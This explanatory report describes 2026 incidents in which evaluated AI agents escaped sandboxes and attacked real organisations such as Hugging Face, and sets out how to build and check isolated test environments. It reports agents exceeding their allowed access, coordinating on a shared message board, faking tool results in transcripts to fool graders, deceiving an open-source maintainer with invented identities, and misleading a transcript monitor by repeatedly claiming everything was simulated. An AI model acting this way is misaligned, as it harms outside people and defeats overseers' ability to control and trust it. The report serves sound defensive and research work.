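OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of secret text, called a flag. The agents worked in separate sandboxes without direct internet access, but they all fetched software packages from one internal service, using the same login. According to the evaluation organisation METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these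 agents. About 95% of those in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI had several warnings about the shared service. Agents had been leaving one another messages in it since May. By 26 May some had used it to reach the internet, which was forbidden, and around then an internal team noticed the messages and the internet access. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day and responders traced the activity to the run, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it.

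After the service failed on 4 July, responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they had found. OpenAI then started a fresh copy of the service and let cyber evaluations resume on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

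| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board in the fresh copy of the service and begin to reach the internet |
| 10 July | An agent finds working login credentials for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and posts them on the board |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's live systems, until Hugging Face shuts them out |
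| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the incident affects OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to agents that are attacking its own infrastructure |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and links the two incidents |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses what happened |

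The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's live server processes, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used an account at another company to store files and took over an application belonging to a customer of the cloud provider Modal. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. It stopped the evaluation, rebuilt the affected systems and removed the shared service from the research environment. By 25 July it had halted all training and use of the research model.

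METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Both groups were small fractions of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched, but METR's transcripts came only from agents that had used the board or taken part in the intrusion, so they provide little evidence about the others. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. Some agents gave out assignments, and others ran experiments that would probably ruin their own task but give the group information. METR concludes that the group reached several results that a single agent probably could not have.

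OpenAI describes the attack as a search for solutions to the tasks, but METR found that most agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flags, but they expected a program to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by a forbidden route. That expectation helped to drive the attack on a real company. It was mistaken as far as METR could tell, because OpenAI ran no such check and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

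The same belief led agents to tamper with their transcripts. METR found faked tool results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This seems to conflict with METR's finding, unless the two are referring to different records. The fakes METR found were small, obvious trials. Even so, testers who rely on transcripts should keep a second record that the agent cannot reach, such as the payment system's log in the invoice workflow.

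METR's investigation had tight limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and could not query the research model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though METR says the removals did not matter to its conclusions except where it notes otherwise. The agreed period, 26 June to 13 July, excluded the events of May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The material was far too much for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR noticed errors in that analysis and could not rule out deliberate deception. Neither report explains why staff let the run continue on 27 June, because OpenAI's handling of the warnings was outside METR's remit and OpenAI is reviewing it separately.

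### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had found three incidents by the next day. In August it found a fourth incident, which had occurred in January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

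The four incidents involved seven runs, all in environments built by the same outside partner, Irregular. Each task was a capture-the-flag exercise in which Claude had to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a flag. The prompts said that Claude had no internet access, but a wrong setting had left a connection open. Anthropic attributes this error to a misunderstanding with Irregular. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look.

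| Model | What went wrong with the task | What the model did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (one run) | The model accidentally made its target unreachable, and the command for giving up did not work | Gained administrator access to an outsider's machine and read one person's details | The model used up its text allowance |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The model could not get the flag from its intended target | Entered a real company's systems, whose name nearly matched the fictional one, and copied user data; in at least one run it also deleted an account | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
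| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | The model found a way onto the internet almost at once | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model (one run) | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into an unrelated company's system | The model recognised a real company and stopped |

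In July, Anthropic judged that the Opus 4.7 incident had the most serious impact, because the model reached several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5's behaviour worried Anthropic most. The model tried to get money for a phone number it needed to open an email account, and it kept going for well over a thousand actions before publishing the package. The package registry removed it within an hour.

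By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions. Anthropic has since notified everyone affected and added monitors that can halt a run. It has also given METR wide access for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. Until METR reports, the evidence on these incidents comes from Anthropic, which developed the models and relied heavily on other AI models to classify the transcripts. Anthropic has examined the January incident only briefly.

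### The UK AI Security Institute's test

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access because they needed to download tools and because a capable human attacker would also be online. AISI tested seven models on two practice networks in 122 runs, with the developers' filters switched off.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are a poor guide to how often either model would do this again, because the runs were not independent. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

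In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It used several invented online identities to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who received a suspicious file opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

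AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July, and staff contained the incident within an hour of the alert. They had no live monitoring of the evaluation itself, which might have caught the behaviour days earlier. AISI worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left and notify the users they had contacted. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding live monitoring. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has also scanned about 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour.

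AISI's evidence comes from one evaluation under unusual conditions. AISI wrote in its technical report, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that it is uncertain how far Mythos 5 recognised that it was dealing with real people. AISI was still working out the scope of an outside review by METR when it published its account.

### An unknown flaw, a wrong setting and a deliberate choice

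| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How agents reached outsiders | Through an unknown flaw in a shared service | Through a connection that people had left open by mistake | Through internet access that AISI had allowed |
| Would a simple connection test have revealed it? | Probably not | Yes | Yes, but nobody would have treated the result as a fault |
| Time until the organisation found out | Nine days from the first break-in at Hugging Face | About seven months for the January run, and about three for the earliest of the others | Three days |

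Anthropic's mistake would have been the easiest to prevent. Someone could have tried to reach an outside address from every machine in the environment, including the practice targets, before the runs began. Anthropic lists such a check and live monitoring among the measures that might have prevented the incidents.

A connection test would not have been enough for OpenAI, because agents could get out only by attacking the service. The flaw was previously unknown, but by 5 July OpenAI had found that agents could take over this service. It closed the holes it had found but kept a shared service in place, and within days agents had found another hole. It would have been safer to run the evaluation without the service until engineers had redesigned it.

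The environment worked as its designers intended. AISI says it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A team that allows a risky connection should therefore set a date to review the decision, and also review it whenever the model changes.

### Tasks that agents could not solve

Many of the agents had no legitimate way to finish their work. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board.

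A task that was never solved is not necessarily impossible. METR reports that ExploitGym's creators believe 30–40% of the target programs cannot be attacked through the specified weakness. That is more than the 22% never solved, so either the estimate is too high or models have sometimes produced correct answers by unintended routes. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to work longer were more likely to probe their sandbox and join the board. Agents may work longer on hopeless tasks, and the 93% figure does not separate the effect of a hopeless task from the effect of extra time.

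Anthropic's experiments come closer to showing a cause. Researchers replayed the internal research model's transcript with instructions changed to let it end a task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model gave up within four turns in every replay that started where its target had disappeared, but within ten turns in only 40% of replays that started later, when it was already examining whether the internet was real. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times during its run, so a working way to end the task might have prevented at least that incident.

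Unsolvable tasks cannot fully explain why agents took unsanctioned actions. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents also took such actions when they had what they needed. In Anthropic's test, Mythos 5 reached the internet on the 30th of its 1,881 actions, long before it had exhausted the permitted routes.

In the invoice workflow, the lesson applies to broken tasks as well as deliberately difficult ones. If the test mailbox fails or the simulated payment service rejects every payment, the agents should have a way to report the problem and stop.

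### Which cues made agents stop

Anthropic also tested whether Claude would have behaved differently with other information. Researchers edited a transcript at a point shortly before a harmful action, let the model continue from there many times, and counted how often it took the action.

Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. In replays, evidence about permission affected the model's behaviour far more than evidence that the target was real. With the transcript unchanged, it acted against the company's site in about 69% of replays. Adding a record that showed a long-established business made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of the replays where it still acted, the model only read data. A message from the operator prohibiting access cut the rate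 to zero.

The model raised the question of who owned the site or whether it was authorised without being prompted in only 1.5% of replays. When researchers asked whether it was authorised, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, it always acknowledged that it had none.

Mythos 5 was harder to stop. When it was about to commit to the malicious package, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the sandbox about 45% of the time, much as before. It abandoned its original route only when the tool output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

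Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays when a reminder of the scope was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. This is a serious limitation because Anthropic's runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. But the researchers inserted these reminders after the model had already gone astray, and an instruction at the start might work better. The results support both stating the scope as an instruction and enforcing it with software.

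OpenAI's agents show that an instruction can fail even when agents understand it. Their prompts said they must use only the specified weakness and would fail if they used another approach. Agents discussed this rule at length and worked hard to get round it. The threat of a failing score may have encouraged them to hide a forbidden method instead of giving it up.

All these experiments start from a transcript in which the model has already begun to misbehave, and in the longer replays another Claude model simulates the results of the tool calls. Because of these weaknesses, the differences between conditions are more reliable than the percentages.

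### Safeguards that were missing from the tests

OpenAI reports that the instructions and tooling of its public products can cut attacks on out-of-scope infrastructure more than a hundredfold, but it calls the experiments preliminary and gives no absolute rates. It credits ChatGPT's tooling in one part of its report and that of Codex, its coding product, in another. It also changed the instructions and the surrounding software together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Still, the reduction is large enough that a team should not assume an agent will behave in a finished product as it does in a bare test setup.

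Anthropic found that the filters on its public models would have blocked all three of its main incidents. Its coding product, Claude Code, has a classifier that reviews an agent's actions before they happen. That classifier would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's.

Another monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. It accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated because the model had written it so often. When researchers hid the model's reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. However, the monitor would probably have missed the incident with the internal research model if that model had not described the harm in its reasoning. A team could run such a monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without it.

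### Operational failures or alignment failures?

An operational failure is a mistake by the people who set up or run a test, while an alignment failure is model behaviour that the developers do not want. The distinction affects what needs fixing, and Anthropic changed its view of the distinction within six weeks.

On 30 July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the model during a test. The prompts had made a false statement about internet access, which arguably gave Claude reasonable grounds to treat whatever it found as simulated. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the internal research model, its newest at the time, had stopped when it recognised a real company.

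By September, Anthropic no longer accepted this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. Researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident without its context, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The internal research model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring, because in replays from that moment it backed off within ten turns only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic now sees two kinds of misalignment in the incidents: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of a task.

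The operational explanation still has considerable support. Anthropic maintains that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Opus 4.7 stopped when it had a clear statement that access was prohibited, and the early Opus 4.6 tried to leave a task it could not exit. Many training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right.

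That argument is weaker for the other two organisations. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, and one of them still deceived real people. AISI accepts that its design choices enabled the behaviour to some degree. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic blamed both security controls and model behaviour. OpenAI itself calls its agents' behaviour misaligned. METR found that some of them wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. One agent refused to join in for ethical reasons, but such hesitation very rarely stopped the others.

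Both developers also found possible causes in training, separate from the operational errors in the tests. OpenAI's training process had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round the limits of their environment, and such probing increased during one of the runs that produced the research model. Mythos 5's training left out some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Anthropic now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

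The causes appear to differ from case to case. Human errors and choices explain how the agents could reach outsiders, but they do not fully explain why Mythos 5 carried on despite strong evidence that its targets were real, or why hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. The early Opus 4.6 incident is the closest to a purely operational failure. Anthropic's revised view deserves some extra weight because it reflects badly on the company's own product, but Anthropic acknowledges that its evidence about what the models internally represented is weak.

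An evaluator can close a connection, repair a task or add a monitor, but only the developer can retrain the model. In Anthropic's simulations, newer models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5, though it is uncertain how reliable those rates are.

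## How is an isolated test environment built and checked?

Engineers use several layers of protection to limit what an agent under test can reach, so that if one fails, another still holds. In August 2026 Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment.

Three isolation layers that each fail in 1% of runs will all fail together in one run in a million (0.01³) only if their failures are independent, which they rarely are. Two network filters that read the same settings file will both fail if it contains a mistake, and an agent skilled enough to defeat one layer is more likely than most to defeat the next.

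### Separating running code from its host

The model behind an agent usually runs on the AI company's servers. Only its actions, such as running a program or opening a file, take place in the test environment. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes how Inspect, its free testing software, stays outside the sandbox and sends in the commands that the model requests. An agent that destroys its sandbox therefore doesn't automatically gain control of Inspect. AISI is still considering how to respond if agents one day attack Inspect from inside the sandbox.

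The host is the machine that runs the sandbox. A container is the lightest form of separation. It gives a program its own files but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, with other containers. Code that takes over the kernel controls everything on the machine. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break out of the virtual machine to reach the host. AISI's toolkit supports both, and AISI recommends virtual machines for high-risk evaluations.

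*Isolation Levels*, part of the documentation for METR's testing platform Hawk, describes a "strict" level that removes special privileges from the sandbox and runs it either in a small virtual machine or on a substitute kernel that shields the real one. If any of these controls is unavailable, Hawk does not start the run. This rule is useful because a missing control may otherwise go unnoticed until an agent exploits the gap.

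Stronger separation can reduce compatibility and speed. Some of Hawk's hardened sandboxes cannot run older programs. In one of the most restrictive settings, where Hawk records every program before it starts, a simple loop started about 35 programs a second, compared with about 410 in a less restrictive setting. This slowdown would hardly affect the invoice agents, since they spend most of their time waiting for the model.

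### Limits on outbound access

An agent separated from the host can still send email or open websites, so engineers also need to limit its network access. The safest starting point is to block everything. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* explains that a Hawk sandbox can initially reach only an internal address directory and the other parts of the same run. It cannot reach other runs, so agents in different runs can't message each other directly. Anyone who wants internet access for a run must request it, preferably by naming each permitted site.

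At the strict level, requests to named sites normally go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks and forwards them. By default, the proxy lets an agent fetch pages but blocks most uploads. METR cautions that a permitted request can still carry information out, so each named site adds some risk.

A sandbox's network rules also don't cover tools that the AI company runs on its own servers, such as web search. METR advises evaluators to treat enabling such a tool as granting network access, and to leave it off in high-risk tests unless the test is about that tool. If the reader agent in the invoice workflow looked up suppliers with the AI company's web search, it could retrieve information about real businesses even if the sandbox had passed every connection test.

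### How a shared service can undo a network limit

On 9 July 2026, two of OpenAI's agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. The network controls, a second layer of isolation, blocked the second agent when it tried to reach the internet, but it then got out through the package service that all the agents shared.

OpenAI had set up that service partly as a protection, so that agents could get software packages from an internal copy without their sandboxes contacting public sites. But a network limit controls only the sandbox's own connections. If a sandbox is allowed to send requests to a service that can reach the internet, the limit depends on the service rejecting every request outside its intended function. A flaw in the service can give every connected sandbox the service's own access. A shared service also connects runs that are otherwise separate,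 as the agents' message boards showed.

The invoice team could easily make this mistake with email. If engineers put the test mailbox on the company's normal mail server, the sandbox connects only to that server, but the server can send mail anywhere in the world. Engineers therefore need to map every service the sandbox can reach, and then everything those services can reach. It is safer to install software packages before the run and give each run its own mail server with no outside connection.

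### Credentials, data and stand-ins

Keeping credentials out of an agent's reach prevents it from leaking them. Anthropic tells outside testers to keep the key for the model service out of the test environment. In Hawk, a trusted program outside the sandbox makes all calls to the model. If a task needs a login for a permitted website, the proxy can add the login to the request after it leaves the sandbox.

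Any credentials that must be inside the test environment should work only there, and preferably for only one run. In July, OpenAI removed the shared login for the package service from new research workloads. Separate logins let responders cut off one agent without affecting the rest and trace each action to a run.

Invented data limits the harm if something leaks, and it can also serve as an alarm. OpenAI is adding tripwires based on deception, and the invoice team could do the same by placing a false password in a file that no task requires. Any attempt to use the password would show that an agent had gone outside its task.

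Stand-ins should run inside the isolated network, but the agents shouldn't be able to alter the part that records results. Hawk can cut a component, such as one that holds the correct answers, off from the network entirely while the trusted software outside still reads it. In the invoice workflow, the payer agent needs to send payments to the simulated payment service but must not be able to edit the service's record of them.

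### Logging and live monitoring

Logs help investigators reconstruct what happened, provided that agents can't change them. Hawk's proxy records the destination and outcome of the requests it forwards. METR warns that this log can lose entries, but the proxy enforces its rules even when logging fails. A team should check that its own blocking does too.

A live monitor can stop an action before it causes harm. Anthropic has built a classifier for its internal evaluations that checks for attempts to escape or aggressively probe the environment, and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside evaluators to use a monitor that can end a run.

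OpenAI aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. It expects teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but staff received an alert in June and let the run continue, so the rule about pausing may matter more than being alerted sooner.

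These time limits are too long for the invoice test, where a run lasts at most 30 minutes and could end before anyone hears of a problem. Software should therefore stop the runs automatically if, for example, a message leaves the test mailbox for an unlisted address. Human review suits ambiguous cases, such as an agent that writes about looking for another way to pay.

### Stopping and resetting the runs

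OpenAI is developing a tool to halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or task. This would help responders who know which test is causing a problem but not which of thousands of sandboxes are involved. Hawk has one command that ends a run gracefully and another that removes it immediately. It also rejects settings that would let a sandbox delay its own shutdown by more than 30 seconds.

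A stop command should also cancel the run's credentials and close its connections, in case something the agent started is still running elsewhere. Engineers should save the logs before they delete anything.

After each run, the testers restore the environment to a saved state. AISI's *Sandboxing*, a page of the Inspect documentation, explains that Inspect can supply separate files for each test case. The reset has to cover every place where an agent could have left something, such as the checker agent's memory, the test mailbox and the simulated payment service. The saved copy must be out of the agents' reach, or an agent could alter it and the reset would restore the alteration.

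### Checks before the first run

Anthropic's first condition for outside testers is a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The sandbox's only outside connection should be to the model service, and testers should verify this configuration before every evaluation.

Testers should also use the model to look for weaknesses in its own sandbox. The model first examines the configuration, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, the environment has no internet access, and ideally the test runs inside a second sandbox. AISI also uses a second layer of containment in SandboxEscapeBench, which AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* presents as the first benchmark to measure systematically whether agents can break out. According to Help Net Security's *Breaking out*, the agent in each of the benchmark's 18 scenarios tries to reach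 a file outside its container, which sits inside a virtual machine that should still hold the agent if it escapes.

Anthropic recommends testing the sandbox at length if the evaluation will involve hundreds or thousands of runs. Suppose an agent would escape in one run in 1,000, and the runs are independent. A check of 100 runs has about a 10% chance of revealing the weakness (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), but an evaluation of 5,000 runs has a 99% chance of at least one escape (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰). A newer model may find weaknesses the old one missed, so testers should repeat even a long check when the model changes.

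METR notes that a substitute kernel may appear to offer dangerous functions that are only imitations. Testers should therefore judge an escape test by whether the agent actually reached the host.

Anthropic's last check is that someone can solve the task in principle. An overly strict network limit can make the task impossible. If an evaluator forgets to list a required site in Hawk, the run still starts normally, but the agent's connections to that site fail. METR recommends a small trial run first, which should expose this kind of mistake.

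Checking the configuration is still partly manual. Hawk does not yet test its sandboxes for escapes or validate the configuration automatically before a cyber evaluation, so METR tells users to read the final network settings themselves. Mistakes are common enough to make this check worthwhile. When Anthropic searched recent internal evaluations, it found various misconfigurations that models had used, although none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

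### What OpenAI and AISI changed

OpenAI's plan for its research environment follows from the failure of the package service. High-risk code must now run in virtual-machine sandboxes behind two separate layers of network control, one in the sandbox and one in the surrounding group of computers, so a compromised sandbox should not be able to remove both. High-risk workloads may not access the internet, either directly or through another service. Workflows that need web content may use only a service that supplies stored copies. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that these sandboxes can reach.

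Much of this work was still under way when OpenAI published the plan in August. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after an agent reached a chatbot outside the environment (Green, 2026, *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*). The incident suggests that OpenAI had become quicker to stop a run but that its environment still had at least one way out.

Before its own incident, AISI had published a sandboxing protocol that rates isolation on three scales: which tools the model may use, how well the sandbox protects its host, and what the model can reach over the network. A senior person responsible for the evaluation and a technical lead choose the levels case by case. AISI has helped METR, Apollo Research and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation adopt the sandboxing software.

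AISI's incident shows why the three scales need separate decisions. The agents ran in virtual machines, and AISI found that none tried to break out or attack its internal systems. The host was adequately protected, but the network was open and the agents used it to target outsiders. AISI is now adding detailed network controls to its practice networks for cyber tests. All its other evaluations already had these controls. AISI is also adding checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

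### Automated testing tools need isolation too

An attacking agent reads whatever its target sends back, so a hostile target can try to mislead it. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* tested this with 12 popular open-source systems for automated penetration testing and seven language models. The researchers played an adversary who controlled the target and knew nothing about the operator or the testing system. They switched on the strongest optional protections and assumed that the operator had changed default passwords and reset the containers after each job.

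In ten of the 12 systems, the adversary could compromise the operator's machine. Three of those ten had no sandbox, so the more informative result is that seven of the nine sandboxed systems failed to prevent the compromise. The researchers found no reliable way to compromise the machine in the other two, though one may exist. In 11 of the 12 systems, the adversary could also obtain secrets such as keys for the model service. The study covers free tools, so commercial products may do better or worse.

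The main weaknesses were unnecessary privileges and poor separation between a system's parts. The researchers conclude that designers should assume the language model will act maliciously, and should limit the damage it can do. They argue that this design will also limit the harm from accidents, because a confused agent can take the same harmful actions as a manipulated one.

If the invoice team uses an attacking agent, that agent needs a separate sandbox from the three invoice agents. The two sandboxes should exchange only emails, through the test mailbox. The attacking agent's sandbox should not contain the testers' notes, other clients' reports or the passwords for their machines.

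### Realism against containment

Each connection that engineers remove makes the test safer but may make it less like real use. AISI had allowed internet access partly for this reason. Without it, an evaluation may underestimate what a capable human attacker could do.

An agent can also infer from a bare environment that it is in a test. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment in which AISI put OpenClaw in a sandbox with almost no network access and asked it to find out as much as possible about its situation. The agent concluded that it was in an evaluation. It also identified AISI by name, worked out an employee's full name and reconstructed a timeline of AISI's research from a list of more than 1,000 model names. Each time staff hid some of the clues, it recovered the same information in another way.

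The experiment shows how difficult it is to hide a test from an agent that looks for signs of one. It does not show how often agents investigate unprompted, because AISI had asked this one to do so. An agent that recognises a test may perform badly to seem less capable. AISI warns that removing more detail may not help, because an empty environment is itself a clue.

A hardened sandbox can also change results simply by breaking software the agents need. Some browsers fail to start in one of Hawk's virtual machines. If the reader agent opened attachments in a browser, it might fail on every invoice in the test but work normally in production. A team that saw no fraudulent payments could mistake the failure for good security. Testers should confirm that benign test invoices go through before they send forged ones.

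The trade-off between realism and isolation is easier for the invoice workflow than for a cyber evaluation, because the agents don't need to browse the web and deal with only a few outside services, all of which engineers can imitate. The team can add realism without an outside connection by making the suppliers' records untidy and giving the machines ordinary business names.

### Is sandboxing enough for very capable agents?

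Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated OpenAI's incident, calls it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments. Her reason is that agents will be much more capable in six months and will keep searching for holes if they have the same motivations as OpenAI's agents did (Sabin, 2026, *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*). She wants developers and governments to work on removing the motive to cheat on tests, and to agree on minimum standards that apply to everyone.

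In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Horatau (2026) sees a familiar design error in OpenAI's setup, which isolated the agents from one another but let all of them reach one component with network access. He argues that engineers have dealt with sandbox failures for more than 30 years. Designers of modern browsers assume that an attacker will eventually break the sandbox, so they add further layers and monitoring to limit the damage. According to Green, OpenAI rebuilt the compromised service in July but left a flaw in the machine's kernel that had been public for weeks, which gives Horatau's view some support.

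Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, place themselves between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They say many safety researchers see the incidents mainly as a crisis of alignment that will get worse as agents learn to reason covertly.

An experiment by Anthropic supports Cotra's point about motives. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other companies' systems. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. Another AI model simulated all the tool results, so the experiment is better evidence about the models' inclinations than about whether they could defeat a real barrier.

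Neither Cotra nor Horatau would rely on a single sandbox. They disagree less about what to build than about how long it will work, which depends on whether engineers can find and close holes faster than agents discover them. Engineers can fix known errors such as open connections and unpatched software, and doing so would have prevented some of the 2026 incidents. But OpenAI's agents also found flaws that nobody knew about, and a more capable agent will probably find more. Three layers look very safe if the chances of getting past each one can be multiplied together, but that calculation no longer applied because the agents shared what they learned.

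A team can disconnect the test environment completely if the agents use an open-weight model that runs inside it. Most agents, however, need a connection to the AI company's model service, which leaves at least one opening that engineers must guard.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* separates risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. It reports that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but that the possible damage keeps growing as agents gain abilities and access. On that basis, sandboxing alone is not enough for a highly persistent agent that has instructions to hack and runs without its normal safeguards. A well-checked sandbox with live monitoring is probably enough for an invoice agent on a released model, because the agent is much less inclined to escape and would gain much less by doing so.

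A sandbox also does not restrict what an agent may do with the systems it can reach. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, gives the example of the gym-booking assistant, whose permissions controlled which part of the booking system it could use but not whose reservation it could change. The payer agent needs access to the payment service, so the team must separately limit whom it can pay and how much.

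### The environment for the invoice workflow

The table shows how the invoice team could apply the layers. Each check has a result that someone can observe and record.

| Live part | Stand-in | Check before the start |
|---|---|---|
| Server that runs the agents' tools | A separate virtual machine for each run | Attempts to reach the host and another run's machine both fail |
| Internet connection | None, except a relay to the AI company's model service | Every machine, including the stand-ins, fails to reach an outside address |
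| Supplier mailbox | A mail server inside the environment that cannot deliver outside it | A message to an outside address that the company owns does not arrive |
| Supplier database | A database of ten invented suppliers | A search finds no real supplier names or bank accounts |
| Payment provider's service | A simulation that records payments | A trial payment appears in the simulation's record, and the payer agent cannot edit that record |
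| Agents' passwords | New passwords for the test | The live systems reject every one of them, and a search finds no live passwords |
| AI company's model service | The real service, through a separate account; the relay holds the key | A search of the sandbox does not find the key, and the AI company's web search is off |
| Service that supplies software packages | Packages installed in advance | The agents start and finish a normal invoice without the service |
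| Checker agent's memory | An empty memory, restored from a saved copy | A harmless marker placed in the memory is gone after a reset |
| Approvers' payment screen | A copy connected only to the simulation | A trial approval changes nothing in the live payment system |
| Logs | A log store outside the sandbox | The agents' accounts cannot change or delete an entry |
| Staff who can switch off the live workflow | A command that stops all test runs, and a contact on duty | Several trial runs stop within an agreed time, and the contact receives the alert |

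An engineer who did not build the environment should check it, because the builder may repeat the assumption that caused a mistake. If anyone changes the model, a network setting or a stand-in, the engineer repeats the checks before the next run.

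## Does testing agents one at a time miss faults in the whole system?

It can, but published experiments support this less firmly than official advice might suggest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) tells organisations that deploy agents to test how they interact, even if evaluators have judged each agent safe. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a system made of safe agents is not necessarily safe, and recommends running the assembled system in a sandbox for several rounds because some failures take time to develop.

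Few studies test the same agents both alone and together. The most direct comparison found a failure that testing only the strongest agent would have missed, but testing every agent would have revealed. This matters to the invoice company because testing its three agents separately costs much less than running the whole workflow.

### How could safe agents make an unsafe system?

One explanation is that agents trust messages from other agents. The checker agent might be suspicious of a stranger's email but accept the same text in a record from the reader agent. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) gave models the same false report by two routes. The models adopted it in 102 of 120 trials (85%) when it arrived as the result of a task they had delegated, and in 18 of 39 (46%) when it was a message from a fellow agent.

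Permissions can also combine across agents. The reader agent handles outsiders' emails and the payer agent can make payments, so together they connect outsiders to the company's money, although neither agent does both. *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), describes an attack in which outside content passes through trusted agents to one that can write code or send email. Each handoff can look valid to the agent that receives it, so the violation becomes clear only when someone traces the whole path.

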